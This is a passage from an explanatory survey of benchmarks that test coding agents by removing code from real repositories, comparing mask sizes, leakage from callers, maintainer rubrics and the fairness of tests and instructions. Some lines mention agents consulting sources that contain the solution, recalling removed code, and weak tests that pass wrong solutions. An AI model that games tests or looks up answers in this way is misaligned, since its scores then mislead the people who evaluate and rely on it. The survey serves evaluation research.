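Supporters of masking can answer that the removed code is independent evidence. Its developers wrote it for their own purposes before the benchmark existed, so they are unlikely to have shared a test writer's misreading of the instruction. A generated test that contradicts how the software works will fail on the original repository, and the designers will notice. This advantage applies only to the reference solution, since language models wrote ABC-Bench's tests too.

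The designers of masked tasks could also borrow BackendForge's search for missing tests. They could write tests for behaviour that the instruction requires but the existing tests don't check, then run them on the original code. If the original code failed a new test, either the test would be wrong or the code would have a bug.

Building a whole service from nothing also doesn't test whether an agent can work within other people's code, because the agent can choose its own structure and naming. Masking does test this, since an agent that restores one endpoint must understand the existing choices and fit in with them. RepoGenesis overlaps slightly with masking because, for the six GitHub services, the researchers in effect masked the whole program by removing the entire implementation and keeping an expanded README.

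### Maintainers' judgement: FrontierCode

All the masked benchmarks described so far, and both benchmarks of new services, grade code by its behaviour. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and changes only what it should. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change.

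*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of a benchmark built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. The maintainers made 150 tasks from 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The agent also receives the project's general guidelines on testing and style, as a human contributor would.

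Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the maintainer considers important. Some criteria are *blockers*, faults that would stop the maintainer from accepting the change. The score is

- 0, if the change fails any blocker;
- otherwise, the total weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose a task gives correct behaviour a weight of 6, readability 3 and the use of data types 1, and treats correct behaviour as a blocker. A correct change that uses types well but is hard to read would score 7 out of 10. A well-written change that doesn't work would score 0 because it fails the blocker.

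The graders use several kinds of check:

| What the maintainer wants to know | How the graders check it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | They run tests. For complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and structure that the agent chose. |
| Does the rest of the project still work? | They run the project's own build and style checks. |
| Are the agent's new tests any good? | They run those tests on the original code, where the tests must fail. |
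| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | They limit which files it may change and by how much. |
| Does the code suit the project? | A language model reviews it against the maintainer's written criteria. |

A published example shows a flaw that behavioural tests miss. The task is to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

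The designers also test the grading more thoroughly than the two admission checks for masked tasks do, because they try it on programs that resemble what agents submit. Each task's creator tries to earn a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether it passes the rubric. The creator must also write four solutions of varying quality and confirm that their scores spread across the range.

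In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, for example, the agent should fix both. The scores published with it were lower and further apart:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
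|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

These are average rubric scores, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth on the new version, which somewhat eases concern about the company's conflict of interest.

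In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the project developers' original change, often because reviewers had found subtle problems in the original. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability. Maintainers had accepted all of the original changes, which presumably passed their tests. A masking benchmark designer who treats the removed code as correct because it works may therefore preserve its mistakes, and tests based on that code may even require them.

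This care took at least 6,000 hours of labour for the first 150 tasks, at 40 hours each, whereas automated masking needs very little human time. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't judge whether a maintainer's blockers are sensible. Agents can use the internet, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders give zero to runs flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. If the graders catch those runs, agents can keep their normal tools and the benchmark doesn't need private code.

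Advocates of masking can reasonably defend grading by tests alone. If designers remove unreliable tests, the rest give the same result every time they run on the same program, and anyone can rerun them. A language model's rating of readability is less dependable. FrontierCode's score also combines different failures, since a zero may mean that the software crashed or that the agent wrote a long warning in the wrong style. A company that wants to know whether agents can produce working software needs those results separately. Designers could also add maintainers' criteria to a masked task and report those results alongside the test results.

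A masking benchmark can also treat the original code as a standard to beat rather than as ideal. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, for which researchers at Berkeley removed the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers. Agents had to replace it with something better, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks. This approach suits work with a measurable result, such as speed, but would be hard to apply to an endpoint that only has to store an order correctly.

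### What evidence can settle

Some of this disagreement is about priorities, such as whether public inspection matters more than secrecy, and experiments won't resolve it. Evidence can help answer four narrower questions: how the amount of code removed changes the task, whether the instructions and tests allow agents to be graded fairly, how often agents recall or look up the missing code, and how well the scores predict an agent's ability to develop software without human help.

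## How much of the original code to remove

Benchmark designers have to decide how much code to remove. Suppose they want an agent to rebuild the discount codes in an online shop. They could delete only the body of one function, `apply_discount`, and keep its name, its parameters and the code that calls it. The remaining code would show where to work, what the function receives and what the rest of the shop does with the result, which would leave the agent little to design.

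They could instead delete everything connected with discounts, which removes the clues but creates two other problems. The checkout may use the same rounding function as the discounts, so deleting that function would break the checkout too. If the tests call `apply_discount` by name, the instruction has to supply that name, because the agent can no longer find it in the code.

### From one function to a whole library

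Early benchmarks removed small amounts of code. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, which removed single lines, calls to other parts of the repository, or function bodies. RepoEval tested *code completion*, in which an editor suggests the next piece of code while a developer types. Small removals suit that purpose because the developer has usually already named the function and written some of the code around it.

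Commit0, released in December 2024, removes far more code. It uses 54 Python libraries. A program converted each file into a *syntax tree*, which represents every function as a separate branch. The program then emptied the public functions, which users of the library call, and deleted the private ones, which only the library itself calls. The agent still has the files, the names and parameters of the public functions, and the documentation, and it can run the library's tests as it works.

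Removing all the code avoids the hardest part of masking, which is deciding which code belongs to a feature and removing it without breaking unrelated features. But the agent then needs a full description of the library from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues point out that Commit0 therefore needs well-organised documentation and tests that run more than 90% of the code, which rules out many projects.

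In 2024, agents could pass some of the tests, but none could fully reproduce a library. Newer models do much better at long tasks of this kind. The makers of the OpenHands scaffold now use Commit0 to test "greenfield" development, or building software from scratch, in their public ranking of language models. When OpenHands (2026) launched the ranking in January, GPT-5.2 Codex worked twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks and succeeded significantly more often. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig's update in *The OpenHands Index* described the Claude and GPT models as clearly ahead of the rest.

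The label "greenfield" fits Commit0 only loosely, because the benchmark supplies most of the decisions about what files and functions the library should have. A developer who starts from scratch has to make those decisions.

### FeatureBench: letting the tests draw the boundary

Zhou and colleagues wanted to remove one feature and leave the rest of the program working. Code rarely shows where a feature ends, so they used tests to find the boundary. Their pipeline works as follows:

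1. It runs each test file on the intact repository and records which functions run and which other functions they call. The result is a *dependency graph*, in which each point is a function and each connection is a call.
2. It takes one test file as the source of the fail-to-pass tests. A language model reads the file and sorts everything it imports into objects that the file tests and objects that merely help the tests run.
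3. It picks up to five other test files to supply the pass-to-pass tests. These must not test the same objects. If too few files qualify, the model has probably mistaken a general utility for a tested object, so the pipeline reconsiders the choice by looking at how often each function is called.
4. Starting from the tested objects, it searches the graph *breadth-first*. It looks at the functions they call directly, then at the functions those call, and so on. If the pass-to-pass tests ran a function, it stays. Otherwise the pipeline marks it for removal and continues to the functions it calls.
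5. The search stops when it runs out of functions or when the marked code reaches a limit, which the pipeline picks at random between 3,000 and 5,000 lines for each task. The pipeline then deletes the marked code.

In the shop example, `test_discounts.py` imports `apply_discount`, which it tests, and `make_order`, which it uses only to create an order to discount. `apply_discount` calls `find_code` and `round_price`, and `find_code` calls `is_expired` and `read_table`. The pass-to-pass tests come from `test_cart.py`, which runs `make_order`, `round_price` and `read_table`.

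| Function reached | Does `test_cart.py` run it? | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_discount` | No | Removes it and looks at `find_code` and `round_price` |
| `find_code` | No | Removes it and adds `is_expired` and `read_table` to the search |
| `round_price` | Yes | Keeps it |
| `is_expired` | No | Removes it |
| `read_table` | Yes | Keeps it |

The agent has to replace three functions. The instruction gives the name and parameters of `apply_discount`, because the tests import it, but the agent must work out that it needs to look up codes and check their expiry dates. It can organise that work however it likes.

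The boundary between removed and kept code depends on what the pass-to-pass tests cover. Suppose the shop also sells gift vouchers, which use `find_code`, but none of the five chosen files tests vouchers. The pipeline would delete `find_code` and break the vouchers. Its final check runs the same five files, so it would miss the damage. Some FeatureBench repositories probably have such faults. They wouldn't directly lower an agent's grade, since the grading tests don't cover the broken code either, but an agent that ran the project's other tests could waste time on failures unrelated to its task.

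### How often the model picks the wrong code

The search also depends on the language model's choice of starting points. To measure the model's accuracy, Zhou and colleagues had experts label all 605 imports in 30 tasks. The experts identified 158 tested objects. The model found 89% of these objects (its *recall*), and 81% of its picks were right (its *precision*).

Those percentages come from 174 picks, of which 141 were right and 33 wrong, and 17 tested objects that the model missed. On average, the model made about one wrong pick per task and missed one object for every two tasks. It classified 92% of the imports correctly overall, but a model that picked nothing would have scored 74%.

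If the model picks wrongly, the pipeline removes too much code. For example, if the model picked `make_order`, the pipeline might delete a function that the tests need for their own setup. Step 3 can expose this mistake, and after the removal the designers check that the tests can still reach the utilities they need.

A missed pick is harder to catch. Suppose `test_discounts.py` also tests `create_code`, which adds discount codes to the shop, and the model overlooks it. The function stays in the repository, where the agent can read it to see how the shop stores its codes. The tests of `apply_discount` still fail, so the task looks sound. The paper's main text requires every fail-to-pass test to fail on the masked repository, but the appendix requires only that the share of them that pass be below a threshold. A sample configuration sets this at 0.3, which would apparently allow almost 30%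 of the tests to pass before the agent starts. Such errors make tasks easier, so they can't explain why agents score so low on FeatureBench.

The limit of 3,000 to 5,000 lines can also leave part of a feature in the repository. The limit probably affects few tasks, since the average reference solution is well under 1,000 lines.

### Removing the repository as well

FeatureBench has two levels. At level 1, the agent works in the masked repository. At level 2, FeatureBench removes the whole repository, and the agent builds the feature as a separate library from the instruction alone. FeatureBench then installs the agent's library, restores the original repository and runs the tests on the agent's version.

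Zhou and colleagues call level 2 "substantially more difficult". An agent at level 1 can see how the missing feature fits into the program, whereas an agent at level 2 has to work out the whole structure. Their results support this only for the stronger agents:

| Model and scaffold | Resolved, level 1 | Resolved, level 2 | Tests passed, level 1 | Tests passed, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 35.2% |
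| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 11.4% | 5.9% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 4.8% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 4.2% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 3.6% | 2.9% | 22.4% | 35.2% |

The percentages imply 166 tasks at level 1 and 34 at level 2, so GPT-5.1-Codex's 5.9% at level 2 represents two solved tasks. A third would have raised it to 8.8%. The share of tests passed is more informative, and by that measure, the four weaker combinations did better without the repository than with it.

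The levels also contain mostly different features, since their unequal sizes mean that at most 34 of the level 1 tasks can have a counterpart at level 2. Features that make sense without their repository may be simpler or more self-contained. If so, comparing the levels would understate how much harder a task becomes when the surrounding code is removed.

Losing the repository may also make some of the work easier. In an empty workspace, an agent doesn't have to find the right files, understand other people's conventions or avoid breaking what already works, as it does at level 1. The surrounding code provides clues but also adds this work, and comparing resolved rates can't separate the two effects.

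### SusVibes: enlarging the hole until the request fits

Zhao and colleagues worried about the size of the mask for a different reason. They built SusVibes to test whether agents write secure code when nobody mentions security. Each task comes from a real vulnerability that developers introduced and later fixed.

One task concerns `verify_password`, a function in the web framework Django that checks a password against its stored, scrambled form. The flawed version returned early in some cases, so an attacker could discover which usernames existed by comparing response times. If the mask covers the whole function, the request can describe only password verification, and the agent has to think of the timing problem itself. With a mask over just the lines that the fix changed, the request would have to specify equal response times, which would reveal the security requirement.

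To produce such masks, the designers use three copies of SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding agents:

1. The first copy starts in the version of the repository just before the fix. It receives the fix for reference only, and deletes a coherent area of code around every line that the fix touches. The deleted area must be at least a set number of times as long as the fix.
2. The second copy reads the deleted code and writes a feature request. It must describe what the feature should do, without explaining how to build it or mentioning security.
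3. The third copy compares the request with the full secure solution, which consists of the deleted code with the fix applied. It tries to justify every part of that solution by something that the request states or reasonably implies.
4. If some of the code goes beyond the request, the designers raise the minimum length and start again with a larger mask.

Masking the flawed version matters because masking the repaired version could leave parts of the repair in place. Roughly 420 of about 450 candidate fixes got through these steps. The final reference solutions average 175 lines, about 30 of which are the security fix.

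The first copy of SWE-agent may add a minimal placeholder only if the file would otherwise contain a syntax error, and it must not leave comments or hints. Masking code this way hides the answer better than leaving empty functions, but it can break more code. In Python, a file that imports a deleted function by name fails when it loads, even if it needs that function for only one small job. The designers confirm that the feature's tests fail after masking, but unlike FeatureBench's designers, they don't describe checking that unrelated features still work.

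The loop in step 4 also only enlarges the mask. When it detects a request that is too narrow for the solution, it deletes more code, but it has no check for a mask that has become larger than necessary.

Larger removals seem harder to restore when they span several files. With SWE-agent as the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the functional tests on 66.9% of tasks whose solution was in a single file, 39.1% of those with two files, and 30.3% of those with three or more. The three other models also did worse on tasks with several files than on tasks with one. In FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues also found that agents passed fewer tests when the missing code was longer. But both comparisons are between different features, and a feature spread over four files may be harder for reasons other than the amount of code removed.

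### Removing the callers

Even a complete deletion can leave a good description of the missing code, because other functions still call it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) calls this "future context leakage" and gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. After the designers delete the function `color_palette`, its name remains in the file's list of public functions. Another file still imports it and calls it several times, once with the name of a palette and a number of colours. A reader can infer from that call what the function receives and roughly what it should return.

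Ma and colleagues object that such calls wouldn't exist if a developer had not yet written the function. Even after the calls are deleted, an unused import or a message such as "saving to disk" can reveal nearly as much, so they wrote a *function removal agent*. A program first lists every place that seems to call the function. The agent then deletes or rewrites the calls, removes unused imports, and looks for other traces. Another agent rates the result from 0 to 5, and anything below 4 goes back for more work.

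Ma and colleagues used these cleaned repositories to test SpecAgent, a code completion system that explores a repository in advance and saves useful information for a smaller model, which later writes the function. The test set had 980 functions from 11 projects. The two smaller models got 27.9% and 28.0% of the functions right with the callers removed, and 30.9% and 34.3% with the callers left in. When a different model explored the repositories, leaving the callers in raised the scores by 3.9 and 2.5 percentage points.

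The callers probably account for some of this improvement, but perhaps not all of it. In the version with callers, SpecAgent gathered its information when the developer asked for the function, so having the function already identified may have helped too. The experiment also used small models that complete one function at a time. A coding agent that can search the repository for every use of a name might get more information from the callers, or might depend on them less.

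Removing a function's callers along with it does not always make the task more realistic. Some developers write the code that uses a function before they write the function, and many write the tests first. A developer who replaces a faulty component can also see all of its callers. Leaving the callers in place misrepresents the task mainly when the benchmark is meant to test adding something new.

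Applying this method to coding agents would also raise a practical problem, because when the removal agent deletes calls to `color_palette`, it changes how seaborn's other charts choose their colours. Ma and colleagues check that the remaining code has valid syntax and rely on the rating agent to judge the rest. That is enough for them because they use the cleaned copy only to gather information. A coding agent would have to work in that copy, so the designers would need to run the project's other tests on it and decide whether the agent should reconnect the callers or the graders should restore them.

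Designers can also hide where code was removed, without removing more of it. The location of the missing code is one of the largest clues in an ordinary mask. *OS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can move software between Windows and Linux. A language model deletes the code for the target system, leaving most of the repository intact, and fills the gaps with ordinary-looking text so that the agent has to find the places that need work. The disguised code must still cause errors, or there would be nothing to repair.

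### Is Commit0 just filling in blanks?

Zhou and colleagues describe Commit0's tasks as closer to "fill-in-the-blank partial completions" than to real development. They argue that Commit0 leaves the definitions and architecture in place, while FeatureBench removes definitions, imports and the associated logic.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) offers some independent support. Its researchers gave agents separate guidance on planning, implementing and verifying their work, and measured which helped most. On 16 of Commit0's libraries, implementation guidance was the most effective in eight of ten settings, and planning guidance was never clearly the best. Planning guidance was the most efficient on ProgramBench, where the agent receives only a compiled program and must recreate it. The researchers attribute the difference to Commit0's files and empty functions,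 which "act as an already decomposed plan". They caution that 16 tasks with one run each give only a rough indication.

However, the same researchers note that Commit0 gives agents all of the tests, so an agent can check each function as soon as it has written it, while FeatureBench normally hides its tests. When FeatureBench's designers revealed the tests in an experiment, scores were much higher. Some of the apparent benefit of an outline may therefore come from the visible tests.

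FeatureBench and Commit0 both give the agent the names and parameters that the tests rely on. Commit0 leaves them in the empty functions, while FeatureBench lists them in the instruction. Both benchmarks remove private helper functions. The main difference is that Commit0 also shows the agent public functions that the tests never call directly, along with the files that contain them.

That difference could still matter in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failures was Python's `NameError`, which occurs when code uses a name that hasn't been defined or imported. They attribute this to the difficulty of tracking references across several files. Commit0's ready-made definitions would presumably prevent some of these errors.

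A benchmark whose tests import code by name cannot remove the outline completely. In an experiment in *The Code of Theseus* (2026), agents had to rebuild 29 of Commit0's libraries from design documents, without the original documentation or the empty functions. The researchers still had to supply a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import, because otherwise every test would have failed before checking anything.

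This criticism of Commit0 is about half right, because the benchmark supplies most of the design but an agent still has to write the working code of an entire library. FeatureBench requires agents to write less code but do more of the design themselves.

The placeholder in ABC-Bench's orders example is closer to Commit0's empty functions, because it keeps the function's name and shows the agent where to work. But the rest of the service still works, unlike in Commit0, and the agent can use that code as a guide.

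ABC-Bench's placeholders are useful because about half of its tasks are in C#, Java, Go or Rust, where deleting a function that other code calls usually prevents the whole program from being built. A placeholder lets the service start, so the tests can distinguish a missing endpoint from a broken program.

But the designers could remove more code without making the instructions ambiguous. ABC-Bench's tests never call a function by name, so a mask could delete the function, its helpers and the code that calls them, as long as the rest of the program still compiled. The instruction would still define the task by the endpoints' addresses and expected replies. ABC-Bench's published examples make little use of this advantage of endpoints.

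### Masking the same feature at several depths

Comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of mask size, because their features, tests and instructions also differ. The closest existing experiment is in *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which masked features in 26 web applications. The agent receives the masked code and can use a complete, working copy of the application through a browser, without seeing that copy's source. The graders replay recorded clicks and check what appears on the screen.

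This arrangement largely solves the problem of the undefined task, because the agent can watch the working copy to learn what the missing feature should do, however much code the designers remove. The agent can also choose its own names and structure. The designers use a language model to reject shallow masks, such as those that merely switch a feature off or delete the calls to it but leave its code in place.

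Kim and colleagues then combined masks for features that depend on one another. In a task-organising application, for example, a user has to create an account before making a board, and make a board before editing its cards. The benchmark's designers could remove only the card editor, or both the boards and the editor. As the number of removed features in a chain rose from one to eight, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64%, and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%.

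Some decline in the success rate is inevitable as more features are removed, because the agent has more to get right. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 96% chance of restoring each feature, it would restore all eight about 72% of the time (0.96⁸), but the actual rate was less than half of that. The published rates don't show whether features are harder to restore when more of them are missing, or whether the features at the end of long chains are harder to begin with.

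The experiment also shows how much features overlap in the code. The designers could often combine two masks automatically, but a language model had to resolve conflicts in 25.6% of the tasks with two removed features and in 89.7% of those with eight. This overlap makes it hard to remove a single feature cleanly.

A direct test would keep the feature the same and vary only what the designers remove with it. For the discount codes, the masks might be:

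| What the designers remove | What the agent can still see |
|---|---|
| The body of `apply_discount` | Its name and parameters, its helper functions and its callers |
| The helper functions too | The name, the parameters and the callers |
| The name and parameters too | The callers |
| The callers too | The rest of the shop |
| The whole repository | Only the instruction |

Every version would need the same hidden tests and the same instruction, including the name and parameters of `apply_discount`. Each agent would attempt every version several times, starting fresh each time. If scores fell sharply when the designers removed the name and parameters from the code, the complaint about blanks would be justified. If scores barely changed, Commit0's empty functions would matter less than its critics suppose, at least when the instruction supplies the same information. A drop in scores on the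 fourth version would show how much the callers help a real coding agent.

Researchers already have most of what they need for this comparison. Kim and colleagues make two kinds of mask, one that removes only the code behind a feature and one that also removes its buttons and menus. FeatureBench's pipeline can produce some features at both of its levels. Change2Task's 900 pairs show that a matched comparison is possible on a large scale. The main difficulty would be selection. The comparison could include only features that designers can remove cleanly at every depth. Those are likely to be the most self-contained features, for which the surrounding code matters least.

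## Whether the instructions and tests grade fairly

A benchmark's designers can remove the right code and still grade agents wrongly. Their tests may pass code that doesn't follow the instruction, which makes an agent's score too high. The tests may also fail code that fully follows the instruction because it differs from the original in some detail they check, which makes the score too low.

### Both errors in one small test

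The orders task from ABC-Bench can produce both errors. Its functional test creates an order and fetches it by its `id`. Besides the status codes 201 and 200, it checks only that the fetched order's `item` field contains "book". The original service passes and the masked one fails, so the test meets both admission checks. Tracing the test by hand through some other possible services gives these results:

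| What the agent's service does | Does it follow the instruction? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the order without its quantity | No | Yes |
| Keeps only the most recent order | No | Yes |
| Stores nothing and returns a book for every request | No | Yes |
| Returns the fetched order inside another field, as `{"id": 7, "order": {"item": "book", "qty": 1}}` | Yes | No |
| Answers a new order with status code 200 | No | No |

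The fourth service fails because the instruction never says that `item` must be at the top level of the reply. An agent could learn this from `get_order`, which the published mask leaves in place, but not if the mask removed that function too.

The test correctly rejects the fifth service, because the instruction specifies 201. If the instruction had been only "create an order", 200 would have been reasonable, since it is HTTP's general success code, and the same test would have rejected a valid solution.

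The two errors can cancel out in a benchmark's total. Suppose an agent writes correct code for a share p of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share a of wrong ones. Then

resolved rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks correctly (p), and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions (r) and accept 20% of wrong ones (a). The resolved rate is then 62%, which is close to the true rate even though, in every 100 tasks, the tests reject six correct solutions and accept eight wrong ones. These errors also make agents look more alike. With the same error rates, a second agent that was right on 50% of the tasks would score 55%, so a real gap of ten points would shrink to seven.

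*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of ability. The benchmark must resemble the work in question, the agent must not have already seen the solution, and the tests must reject incorrect work. A failing score is evidence of inability only if the tests also accept correct work.

### Who checked ABC-Bench's tests

GPT-5 wrote ABC-Bench's tests as well as its instructions. Yang and colleagues rely on the admission checks to filter out "flawed test logic" and tests that can't detect missing code. The checks catch some of both, but they would not expose the three faulty services that pass the orders test.

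A human reviewer might have noticed those gaps, but Yang and colleagues don't mention the tests in either of their accounts of human review. Their ethics statement describes authors checking only titles and descriptions. The fuller account in the main text is mainly about whether the tasks are realistic, and a realistic task can still have a test that doesn't check the quantity.

A gap of this kind could matter more in the task about readers' comments, where, according to the instruction, only a comment's author may delete it. A test in which an author deletes their own comment could pass both admission checks. But unless a second user also tried to delete the comment, the test would accept a service that let anyone delete any comment. Yang and colleagues don't print the tests for that task.

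The paper's analysis of failures can't separate agents' mistakes from failures caused by requirements missing from the instructions. It classes 30 of GPT-5's failures and 49 of Qwen3-Coder's as "logic errors", a category that includes wrong status codes and replies with the wrong fields. Many of these are probably real mistakes, but some may be reasonable choices on points the instruction left open. The paper concludes that the strongest models fail mainly at "complex business logic", but supporting that would require comparing each failure with the wording of its instruction.

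### How many faults agent-written tests miss

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write tests for 165 open-source command-line programs. Each program came with a detailed description of its behaviour and a set of *mutants*, which are copies with one deliberate fault each. There were 74 mutants per program on average. The agent received only the description and had to write a full set of tests.

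The researchers ran those tests on the working program and discarded any that it failed. They then counted how many mutants the remaining tests caught:

| Model | Tests that the working program passed | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
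| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

The best agents understood the descriptions. Programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote from them passed 91.8% of the reference tests, but the tests it wrote still missed almost half of the faults.

Many of the missed faults involved combinations of inputs. One program has a search command that accepts several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tried two files and caught it. In another case, the program was supposed to print a script for the Elvish command-line shell, but the mutant printed one for a different shell. Claude Opus 5's test missed this because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

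In an experiment especially relevant to masked tasks, Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the working program while it wrote the tests. The share of its tests that the program passed rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Likewise, the first admission check removes tests that contradict the original program but doesn't add missing ones.

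These figures can't be applied directly to ABC-Bench. GPT-5 could read the source code while it wrote ABC-Bench's tests, which may have helped it find cases to try. A group of endpoints is also much smaller than a whole program, and agents tended to write stronger tests for programs with fewer requirements. The mutants were unusually subtle, since 73% of them failed exactly one reference test, and many of agents' real mistakes may be easier to detect. On the other hand, GPT-5 is older than all six models in the experiment.

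The results also don't show that models can't write thorough tests, because a coding agent wrote the reference tests too. But that agent could build on each project's own tests and observe the working program, and people and automated checks then audited its work. ABC-Bench's pipeline also had access to the working program, but Yang and colleagues don't describe an audit of the tests.

### A flawed program as an extra check

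Zhao and colleagues had a wrong but realistic solution for every SusVibes task, namely the vulnerable code that developers later fixed. They could therefore run three versions of the code, first against the functional tests alone and then against the functional and security tests together. They kept a task only if it gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Functional and security tests |
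|---|---|---|
| Masked | Fail | Fail |
| Original, with the vulnerability | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired | Pass | Pass |

The vulnerable version makes this check stronger than the usual two. It is a complete program that developers wrote and believed to be correct, so the security tests have to catch a plausible mistake as well as a missing feature. The functional tests also have to accept both the vulnerable and the repaired versions, though these are very similar because the repair is a small part of the average solution.

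The check covers only one known fault per task. An agent could introduce a different vulnerability and still pass, especially because the average task has only 3.5 security tests.

Other designers could apply the same idea to bugs of any kind, not just security flaws. If developers once corrected a rounding error in the shop's discount codes, the project's history contains a version with the error. Designers could run their tests on that version and, if it passed, add a test that catches the error.

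### What the instruction leaves out

FeatureBench's instructions average about 4,800 words and include the interface that the tests use. Zhou and colleagues write that this "guarantees that a correct implementation will pass all associated tests".

An interface description tells the agent how the tests will call a function, but the tests may also check details of the result. If the original code has no documentation, a language model writes documentation from the code and can leave out a detail that a test depends on.

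A few omissions could affect many tasks, because the average task has about 63 fail-to-pass tests and an agent must pass them all. If each test had an independent 1% chance of requiring something the instructions don't state, about 47% of tasks would contain at least one such test (1 − 0.99⁶³). The 1% is only an illustration, and tests within a task aren't independent, since one missing detail can affect several of them.

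Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments that bear on this, using a random set of 30 tasks that they call the Lite set:

| Version of the tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: hidden tests and full instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Without interface descriptions | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| With visible tests | 18 of 30 (60%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
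| Before an engineer revised the instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |

Without the interface descriptions, Gemini solved two fewer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex one fewer. The models had solved too few tasks with the descriptions for the experiment to measure the effect well, though Zhou and colleagues call the drop a "marked decline". It is more surprising that the models still solved six tasks between them, since the tests call functions by name. The models may have worked out the names from the remaining code or remembered them from training.

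Showing agents the tests had a much larger effect. Gemini solved 15 more tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 13 more, so these tasks were evidently within the models' ability. Visible tests reveal unstated requirements and help agents find mistakes, and the scores don't show which mattered more. To find out, researchers could keep the tests hidden but state every requirement they check in the instructions. If scores rose to around 60%, missing requirements would be the main problem. If scores barely changed, the agents would mostly have lacked a way to check their work.

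The types of error partly show whether the grading is fair. Claude Opus 4.5's most common error, using an undefined name, is a coding mistake no matter how clear the instruction is. Among the remaining failures, the most common were failed assertions, in which the program runs but produces a different result from the one the test requires. Zhou and colleagues take these as a sign that the instructions contained enough information to write a complete program. But an unstated requirement would usually cause a failed assertion too, so someone would have to examine these failures individually to find out whether the instructions were at fault.

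The engineer's revision added at most one solved task per model, though GPT-5.1-Codex passed 60.2% of the fail-to-pass tests, up from 53.9%. According to the guide for this work, a competent engineer should be able to complete each task using only the instruction and the remaining code. But the engineer judged this by reading, without attempting the tasks. The engineer could also consult the original code to learn what a function was meant to do, which makes a missing detail easy to overlook.

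The published Lite results also seem to come from the revised instructions, because the scores match to the decimal place. The paper describes no similar revision for the other 170 tasks.

### Whether more instruction helps

A benchmark designer might respond to these doubts by writing longer instructions. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, tested which kinds of information help an agent rebuild a whole library. They defined five:

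- an overview of the repository;
- descriptions of its important functions;
- details of its algorithms and design;
- examples of tests;
- steps for rebuilding it.

These can be combined in 31 ways. For each combination and each of five small Python libraries, a model read the library and wrote an instruction file. The same model then rebuilt the library from that file alone, and the researchers ran the original tests on the result. They did this with two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, which produced 310 rebuilt libraries in total.

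None of Gemma 4's libraries passed every test. About 98% of GPT-5.4's libraries compiled, but only 13% passed every test. Each kind of information appeared in the files for 80 of its libraries:

| Information included in the file | GPT-5.4 libraries that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding steps | 13 of 80 |
| Example tests | 10 of 80 |
| Function descriptions | 9 of 80 |
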